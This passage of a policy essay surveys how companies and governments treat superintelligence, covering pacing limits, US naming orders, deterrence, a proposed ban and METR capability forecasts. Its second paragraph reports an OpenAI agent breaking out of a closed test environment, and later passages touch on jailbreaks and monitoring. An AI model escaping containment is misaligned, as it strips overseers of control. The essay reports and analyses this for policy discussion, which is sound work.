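Altman and Brockman leave out most of what a working rule would need. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal also found no timetable or role for government in the essay. Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*. That may be too harsh, since requiring companies to prove that their monitoring works could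 stop those that fail to do so. But Downes has a point as long as each company judges its own proof.

The essay does change how OpenAI uses superintelligence in its arguments. In April the company wrote as though superintelligence were certain to arrive. In November it said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, so planners should consider a future without superintelligence. OpenAI had already acted on this position. According to Constantin, the company said that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

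Even a strict limit of this kind might do little to protect wages. OpenAI wants to keep AI within human control, and a system only slightly better than the best accountants could be easy to monitor. But if that system were cheap, it could still replace most accountants, and the questions in the April paper about taxes and wealth would remain.

On the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. He thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

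Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, and this delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a period of 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

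The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which could give researchers time to find a fault or lawmakers time to pass an emergency bill. The longer waits depend on the legislation that Amodei described in June as too slow.

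### Marketing, inevitability and lobbying

Many critics of the April paper doubt OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that the paper appeared while OpenAI faced growing competition, an approaching stock market listing and pressure to live up to its own hype. A company in that position benefits if investors believe superintelligence is coming and voters believe its makers will act responsibly. Goldman reported that critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that generous talk about the future would distract from rules the company could face now.

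OpenAI's policy proposals may be useful even if the company's motives are selfish. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* advises skepticism toward recommendations from an $852 billion company, yet finds in them "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas". The computer scientist Vincent thought many of them quite good. Gardels, who edits Noema Magazine, is also suspicious of large technology companies but considers OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything from public policymakers. OpenAI also warned, as advertisers seldom would, that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", a passage quoted by DIGIT. The warning doesn't bind OpenAI to anything, but lawmakers can quote it when they propose a tax on the company.

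Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, objects on free-market grounds. He opens with OpenAI's own warning about the risks of superintelligence, and he regards schemes to control AI as tools that progressives would use to control society. OpenAI has said that regulation should not entrench established companies, but that won't satisfy someone who distrusts the regulators themselves. His objection is stronger against large permanent programmes adopted before anyone knows whether they are necessary than against a safety net that expands only when people lose their jobs.

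One complaint about the argument itself is that it treats superintelligence as inevitable. OpenAI wrote in April that "we" are moving toward superintelligence, as if this were happening independently of its own work, although it is one of the companies developing the technology. After the November essay, Landymore (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman sounded like a headline in a satirical newspaper, since he runs one of the laboratories responsible for that progress.

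OpenAI's best reply is that rivals would continue if it stopped, so society has to prepare whatever a single company does. That is a reason to prepare for superintelligence, but it doesn't make superintelligence certain, because rivals also make choices and governments can restrict them. OpenAI's own call for shared limits only makes sense if companies can agree to hold back. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* doubts that all the leading developers will. If nobody knows whether they can agree, a government needs to plan for both outcomes, and the April proposals mainly cover the case where they don't.

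The charge about OpenAI's lobbying is the easiest of these to check. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* recounts that OpenAI vigorously opposed the bill and argued that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Two years later the company recommended audits and incident reports. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, told Goldman that he hoped for more constructive engagement "instead of attacking politicians" who push the policies OpenAI now endorses.

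The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Liability for catastrophic harm is not among OpenAI's twenty ideas, and a company can favour audits while opposing lawsuits, or change its mind after two years of rapid progress. But liability is the part of SB 1047 that could have cost OpenAI the most money. OpenAI's list names no bills, whereas Amodei named three state laws that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois, so readers can compare his essay with the company's conduct.

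## How governments use the assumption

Governments use the word "superintelligence" as a new name for AI, as a prize in a race between countries, and as a danger that the law should prevent. Politicians often mix these uses. In the week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. He could have meant machines beyond human ability or the AI products already on sale, and the two meanings would justify different policies.

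### A new name for AI

Trump made the name "Super Intelligence" official on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434. Federal agencies must now use it, or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and for now the legal definition of AI stays the same.

A new legal definition may follow. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one for Congress. Dickey explains that the draft must also address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action. On 6 December, Giella still explained the official term by referring to the old statute. A draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

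The White House defends the name by arguing that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, so "artificial" understates what they can do. The public consultation was a poll on Trump's social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc. The winning phrase was already in use, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

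The statute had already grouped spam filters and frontier models under the name "artificial intelligence" before the order was issued. The order removes the separate word for the most capable systems. Before September, an official could write that a department was ready for AI but not for superintelligence, a statement that contradicts itself in the new vocabulary.

Without this distinction, governments can misallocate money for inspections. For example, a department might have 200 AI systems, of which 199 are filters, chatbots and forecasting tools and one is an agent that can find and exploit security holes. If the department divides 2 million equally to inspect its "Super Intelligence", each system gets 10,000. If a serious test of the agent costs 500,000, this covers only 2% of it, while the spam filters get more attention than they should. To avoid this, inspectors would need to sort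 the systems by capability first and have a term for the dangerous ones.

The US government already has such a term. In June 2026 Trump signed an earlier order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which creates a category called "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials can therefore single out the most capable systems when an order sets its own threshold. The confusion is worse in general documents such as strategies, budgets and speeches, which rarely define their terms.

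Officials have adopted the name "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme for AI supply chains, as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Wiley reports that NIST, the standards agency, has told readers it is updating its communications.

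Some politicians outside the federal executive branch are openly resisting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage would restore the distinction, but "SI" would then mean one thing in Congress and another in federal agencies.

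### A prize to win

The US government described AI as a race long before it adopted the new name. In the introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promised policies for "near-term execution" in pursuit of "global AI dominance". Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, described a race for global technology dominance (text in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*). A month later, another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". These documents would read much the same if superintelligence were impossible, because a country can want the best AI industry for the same reasons it wants the best aircraft industry.

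The bolder claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" implies that the race has an end and that the country in second place can't catch up afterwards. Whether a small lead lasts depends on how AI improves.

Suppose two countries run equally good AI programmes, but one started six months earlier. If capability doubles every 12 months in both, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. That is an advantage but not a permanent victory, because the rival reaches each level six months later. Now suppose that AI speeds up its own development, so that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After 22.5 months, the leader has doubled its capability four times, to 16 times its starting level. The rival, after 16.5 months, has completed only one doubling.

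Trump's slogan fits the second case, though he has not said which he expects. Even in the second case, chips, electricity or a shortage of good experiments would slow the leader at some point, and spies could steal the model. A government should care about keeping its industry healthy for decades if it expects the first case, and about a few critical months if it expects the second.

Another weakness of the phrase as a guide to policy is that a country could win the race and still lose control of what it built. Trump came close to acknowledging this in early December, when he told reporters that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, according to Giella.

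### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the naming order, Trump also signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised four layers of safeguards, including internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it morally binding. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

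The advantages of a voluntary accord are that companies can start on it at once and that they know more than officials do about where their systems fail. But a company that breaks a moral promise risks only its reputation, and the pressure to break it is greatest when a rival is about to pull ahead. Amodei signed the accord but asked for legislation again in November, so he evidently did not see one as a substitute for the other.

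Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its purpose is to keep America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", and to improve the lives of all Americans. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

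The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to settle what the federal government is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The report is due at the end of January 2027 if the 120 days began in early October, when the Journal broke the story, or in February if they began in mid-October, when members adopted a charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

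Wallstreetcn sets out how the members divide the work:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, deals with the AI companies.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, deals with operators of critical infrastructure and other industries.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, covers consumers, including children's safety, privacy, free speech and religious freedom.

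The group will also review current law, possible legislation and the government's response to data leaks, cyberattacks and "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. None of the three deputies is responsible for wages, taxes or benefits, an odd gap given that the group was set up to handle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Bessent's department could take up those subjects, but the announced tasks don't include them.

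Members may also struggle to agree. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described the job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Early coverage also differed in emphasis. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) stressed restraint in regulation, while Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

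The warning would carry more weight if the Force could block a product, but Trump's June order doesn't give it that power. The order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but rules out using that scheme to create a mandatory licence. Prosecutors and consumer regulators can still act once someone breaks an existing law, but that comes much later than Amodei's tests before release.

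### Deterring a rival's attempt

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is based on the idea that if the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Schmidt once ran Google. Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

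*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its deterrence system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could gain a lasting military advantage over everyone else. If instead it lost control of the system, the disaster could spread across borders. Its rivals are in danger either way.
2. Those rivals can interfere before the project succeeds. They can spy on it, corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, or in the last resort bomb the data centres.
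3. A government that expects this has little to gain from a sudden bid for dominance, so it holds back.
4. Governments can make the standoff safer by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, by building data centres away from cities and by letting rivals inspect some of their work.

The strategy also includes tight control of advanced chips and model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, to keep them from terrorists. It includes more chip manufacturing at home as well, since a country that depends on Taiwan for chips could lose its supply in a war. Both measures make sense even for AI well short of superintelligence, but the deterrence argument depends on the assumption of superintelligence, because few governments would bomb a data centre to stop AI that only improved office work.

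In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that a government can deter only what it can detect, and that progress in AI is much harder to see than a missile silo. Developers can spread work over many sites, and a better algorithm can let a modest cluster of chips do what once required a huge one. Rivals may therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

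A simple calculation shows how much rests on this. Suppose a rival's success would cost a country 1,000, sabotage works half the time, and sabotage costs 100, including the risk of retaliation. If *p* is the chance that the project succeeds when left alone, sabotage pays when

0.5 × *p* × 1,000 > 100

which means when *p* is above 20%. A secret project with a real chance of 40% goes unharmed if it looks from outside like 5%. An ordinary commercial data centre with a chance of 2% becomes a target if it looks like 25%.

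Talk of a prize can also make sabotage more attractive. If leaders come to believe that the loser of the race loses twice as much, the loss in the example rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and sabotage becomes worthwhile at any chance above 10%. Trump's slogan, if Chinese leaders take it literally, makes an attack on American data centres easier to justify, and so does the official vocabulary. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force should ensure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", and a foreign analyst has to guess whether he meant a project to surpass human minds or the American software industry.

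Hendrycks and colleagues expect large data centres and well-placed spies to make a serious project detectable, and step 4 of their argument is meant to reduce mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about whether a decisive project would have to be large. If it would, other governments could learn a good deal about it from satellites and electricity bills. If a small team could succeed with a new idea, deterrence would be unreliable, and so would most other kinds of control, including a ban.

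After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*). If one country's AI agents accidentally attack another's computers, a phone call could keep the second country from treating the attack as sabotage.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" without describing any. In its account of the talks, China said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included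 this. None of these promises limits AI capability, and neither country has said how it would check the other's compliance.

### A danger to prevent

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence by law. According to Roll Call, their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress has set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department has issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a product to the public. A scientific board would advise the department.

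The bill's list of precursor characteristics would let regulators act before a system became too dangerous to switch off, but harmless systems can show the same warning signs. Suppose 5 of the next 100 advanced models are on course to become dangerous. A test that catches all 5 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 95 would ban 25 models, 20 of them safe. A developer would call those 20 mistaken bans ruinous, while someone who thinks a single dangerous model could end civilisation would consider them a small loss.

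Sanders compares the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic, and argues it is irresponsible to let companies build stronger systems while their leaders admit to losing control. Casar says no other industry sets safety rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. He also says the pause would not cover all AI, and hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

People in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because China could use the time to catch up or move ahead. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. But the American pause would begin first, so other governments would know that the United States had already stopped, whether or not they signed. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think a moratorium would fail without a way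 to verify and enforce it.

Supporters reply that a country which has already stopped can more credibly ask others to stop, and that because American companies are ahead, a pause of a few months would not necessarily hand China the lead. But the bill sets no fixed length for the pause, which would last until a department that does not yet exist has finished its rules. A modest lead might survive a year's pause, but lawsuits and staffing problems could stretch it to four years, and the lead almost certainly would not survive that.

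Some people share the sponsors' fear but don't support them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Either agreement would avoid the problem of stopping alone but would need China's consent.

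The White House's position is very different from all of these. Trump told the UN that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Wiley, Kratsios argued before the Security Council the next day that new international bodies could constrain innovation. The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September. In early December Sanders was still urging Congress to act, this time by declaring AI a "national emergency".

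The sponsors plan to stop superintelligence, so they need no programme for living with it. But AI that stayed legal could still replace many office workers, as it could under OpenAI's proposed limits.

### Do official plans cover the economy?

Few official papers discuss what superintelligence would do to an economy, and those closest to the subject mostly treat AI as an industry to build up. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that red tape would smother AI "at this early stage", and recommends asking businesses and the public which federal rules hinder it. The House Science Committee (2026) summarises the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also proposes a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on jobs and prepare scenarios for several levels of impact. This hub is the closest the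 plan comes to economic preparation, and it would suit a range of futures, including one in which AI changes little.

Trump's June 2026 order is narrower still. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new way to attack computers. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defences of government networks, and the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials share information about software flaws and fix them. Officials also had to look for grant money for tools that find such flaws. The order does not mention superintelligence, and the Treasury's part in it does not involve taxes or spending on people who lose their jobs.

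Congress has come closer to planning for AGI, but only for the armed forces. In its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, it required the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI may develop, including toward AGI, and how that would affect military operations and competition with rivals. Congress did not ask it to study the effect on the tax revenue that funds the military. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, about when the Super Intelligence Force's report is due.

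The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 mentions AGI as a possible result of the next generation of models. In response, it proposes very large computing centres, better access to data and more training in AI skills. The EU addresses the danger separately in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which says developers of the most capable models should assess the risk that people lose control of these models. Neither document covers how to prepare public finances for superintelligence.

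Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 likewise concentrates on growth, with 50 recommendations that include a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. An earlier paper by the Government Office for Science, written for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, does more to prepare for uncertainty. It describes five possible versions of 2030, including one in which AI puts many people out of work and another in which it disappoints users and investors. The paper presents these as scenarios and does not choose one on which to base a budget.

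China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It sets targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy also calls for assessing the risk to jobs and steering innovation toward uses that create work. So Chinese officials are planning for economic disruption from widespread use of AI, which could happen with or without superintelligence.

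| Paper or body | Role of superintelligence or AGI | Economic planning for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | None; AI is a race | No, though it proposes job-market scenarios |
| US order on advanced AI, June 2026 | None; AI is a security matter | No |
| US naming order, September 2026 | A name for all AI | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | A name and a prize | None announced |
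| Pentagon steering committee | AGI is a possibility to study | No, military only |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A danger to ban | No |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan | AGI is a possible next step | No, investment in computing and skills |
| British AI Opportunities Action Plan | AI is a source of growth | No |
| British scenarios for 2030 | Advanced AI is one possibility among several | Partly, through a scenario of job losses |
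| Chinese "AI Plus" policy | AI is a technology to spread | No, though it covers job risks from AI in general |

Officials may have sound reasons for this. Voters can judge a new computing centre within a few years, whereas a tax reform designed for a world without wages could look absurd if wages keep rising. Security agencies are used to preparing for unlikely disasters, while finance ministries usually budget for a single central forecast. But a government that tells citizens AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and then budgets as though wages will continue much as before, is relying on two different predictions. Which one deserves more trust depends partly on how soon AI could do most paid work.

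## Whether the transition is close

The best evidence that AI could soon do most paid work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. METR estimates that this limit now doubles about every 3.6 months.

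### What a time horizon measures

METR calls this length the time horizon and introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then give the same tasks to AI systems. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which a system succeeds half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

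P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the system completes 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 90% of those that take three.

The 27 hours are the person's working time, and the AI may finish much sooner. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that METR can check. The measured length of a task depends on whom METR times, because a programmer who has looked after a system for years may need only an hour to fix a fault that would take a newcomer two days.

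Performance on long tasks is the hardest to measure. After METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November.

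Outside analysts have found faults in METR's estimates that affect the time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, a bias that remains untested.

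Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard the tasks are for machines. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easy range by March 2025, so it can't explain the rise in time horizons from one hour to 27.

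### Extending the trend

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from 27 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 for a month, and log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 for a year

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks after about 9 months, in late summer 2027, and year-long tasks after about 22 months, in autumn 2028. Other reasonable assumptions give different dates.

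| Assumption | Months until month-long tasks | Months until year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| Same, but today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 27 |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | 11 | 26 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% longer | 10 | 29 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter | 9 | 17 |

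The 4.2-month doubling time is the 20 months between March 2025 and November 2026 divided by the 4.75 doublings from one hour to 27 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is only a rough check. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. A large error in the estimate of today's horizon would move the date for year-long tasks by only four or five months, while a return to the older pace would delay it to mid-2030.

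The trend could speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, but it could also slow down. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Developers have been putting a growing share of their computing power into this training, and that share cannot keep growing indefinitely. Long tasks also make poor training material, because the developer learns whether an attempt succeeded only once it is over.

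Even an AI with a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, would fail at half of year-long projects, and an employer would need a way to identify the failures. A project of five consecutive tasks, each with a 50% chance of success and no checks in between, would succeed about 3% of the time. METR would also struggle to confirm that AI had reached that horizon, because timing three people on each of 20 year-long tasks would take 60 person-years.

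### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

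In September OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, roughly what 440 people working full time do in a year.

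These results show that AI can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, provided that a computer can check the answer. It does not matter if thousands of agents fail, because Lean rejects every wrong proof and only one correct proof is needed. A company that asks 10,000 agents for a new business strategy has no such test for identifying a good one.

How much the AI did on its own is less clear. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof came from a person assisted by AI. OpenAI's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform a person with such assistance. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the proof's method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

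### AI's share of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, all the dates in the table move closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains.

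A year's progress takes six months at twice the old speed and about nine months at 1.3 times the old speed. Readers can't judge for themselves which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that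 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of these figures measure effort. Three agent-days of work add nothing to progress if a researcher throws the work away, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

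*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's follow-up report in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. On METR's tasks, the best models have a 50% success rate at 27 hours, so a model that looks capable of three working days' work there may manage only a few hours' work on OpenAI's tasks.

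The gap is wider when the standard is 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the time horizons that METR's trend would predict for the models OpenAI and Google use internally. The predicted horizons were 33 times the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the actual horizon at Google. For the strongest models available in September, the prediction was 26.7 hours, while the actual horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

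Critics answered that some of the tasks in company records may be impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong basis for such estimates, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. If the 33-fold gap is real but constant, real work would lag behind METR's tests by about five doublings, or 18 months, which would delay the transition but not prevent it. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If growth stays that slow, the delay will keep getting longer.

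### Why the economy may change more slowly

Some researchers accept that AI is improving fast but expect its economic effects to take much longer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon the economic effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

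Part of their argument is that AI shows a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that a computer can verify and open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents conducted open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. Reviewers at leading AI conferences also reject most papers by people, so this is a high standard, but a replacement for human researchers would have to meet it.

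METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

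These results describe the models of 2026. METR found them improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as checkable ones, and the gap between the two can widen for a time even while models improve at both. If skill learned on checkable problems carries over to other work, progress in office work should follow progress in mathematics fairly soon. Otherwise developers will need a new way to train judgement, and nobody can predict from METR's trend when they will find one.

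The rest of the argument would hold even if the chasm closed. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials take years however quickly someone finds a drug. If finding a drug takes four years and testing and approving it takes eight, AI that cuts the search to one month reduces the total from 12 years to a little over eight. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to look for faster ways to test drugs, perhaps partly in computer simulations, so in their view the date of the transition depends on what institutions decide.

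*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories began using electric power in the 1880s but saw a large rise in productivity only in the 1920s. Many owners had at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they built new factories around small motors on each machine.

People who expect a fast transition can reply that AI could do much of the reorganising. A new firm run mostly by AI would have no old ways of working to change, and could take customers from slower rivals within months. This is most plausible for products that customers buy online and can easily replace, such as software or translation, and much less plausible for hospitals, power stations or courts, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and public trust.

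### Productivity and software output so far

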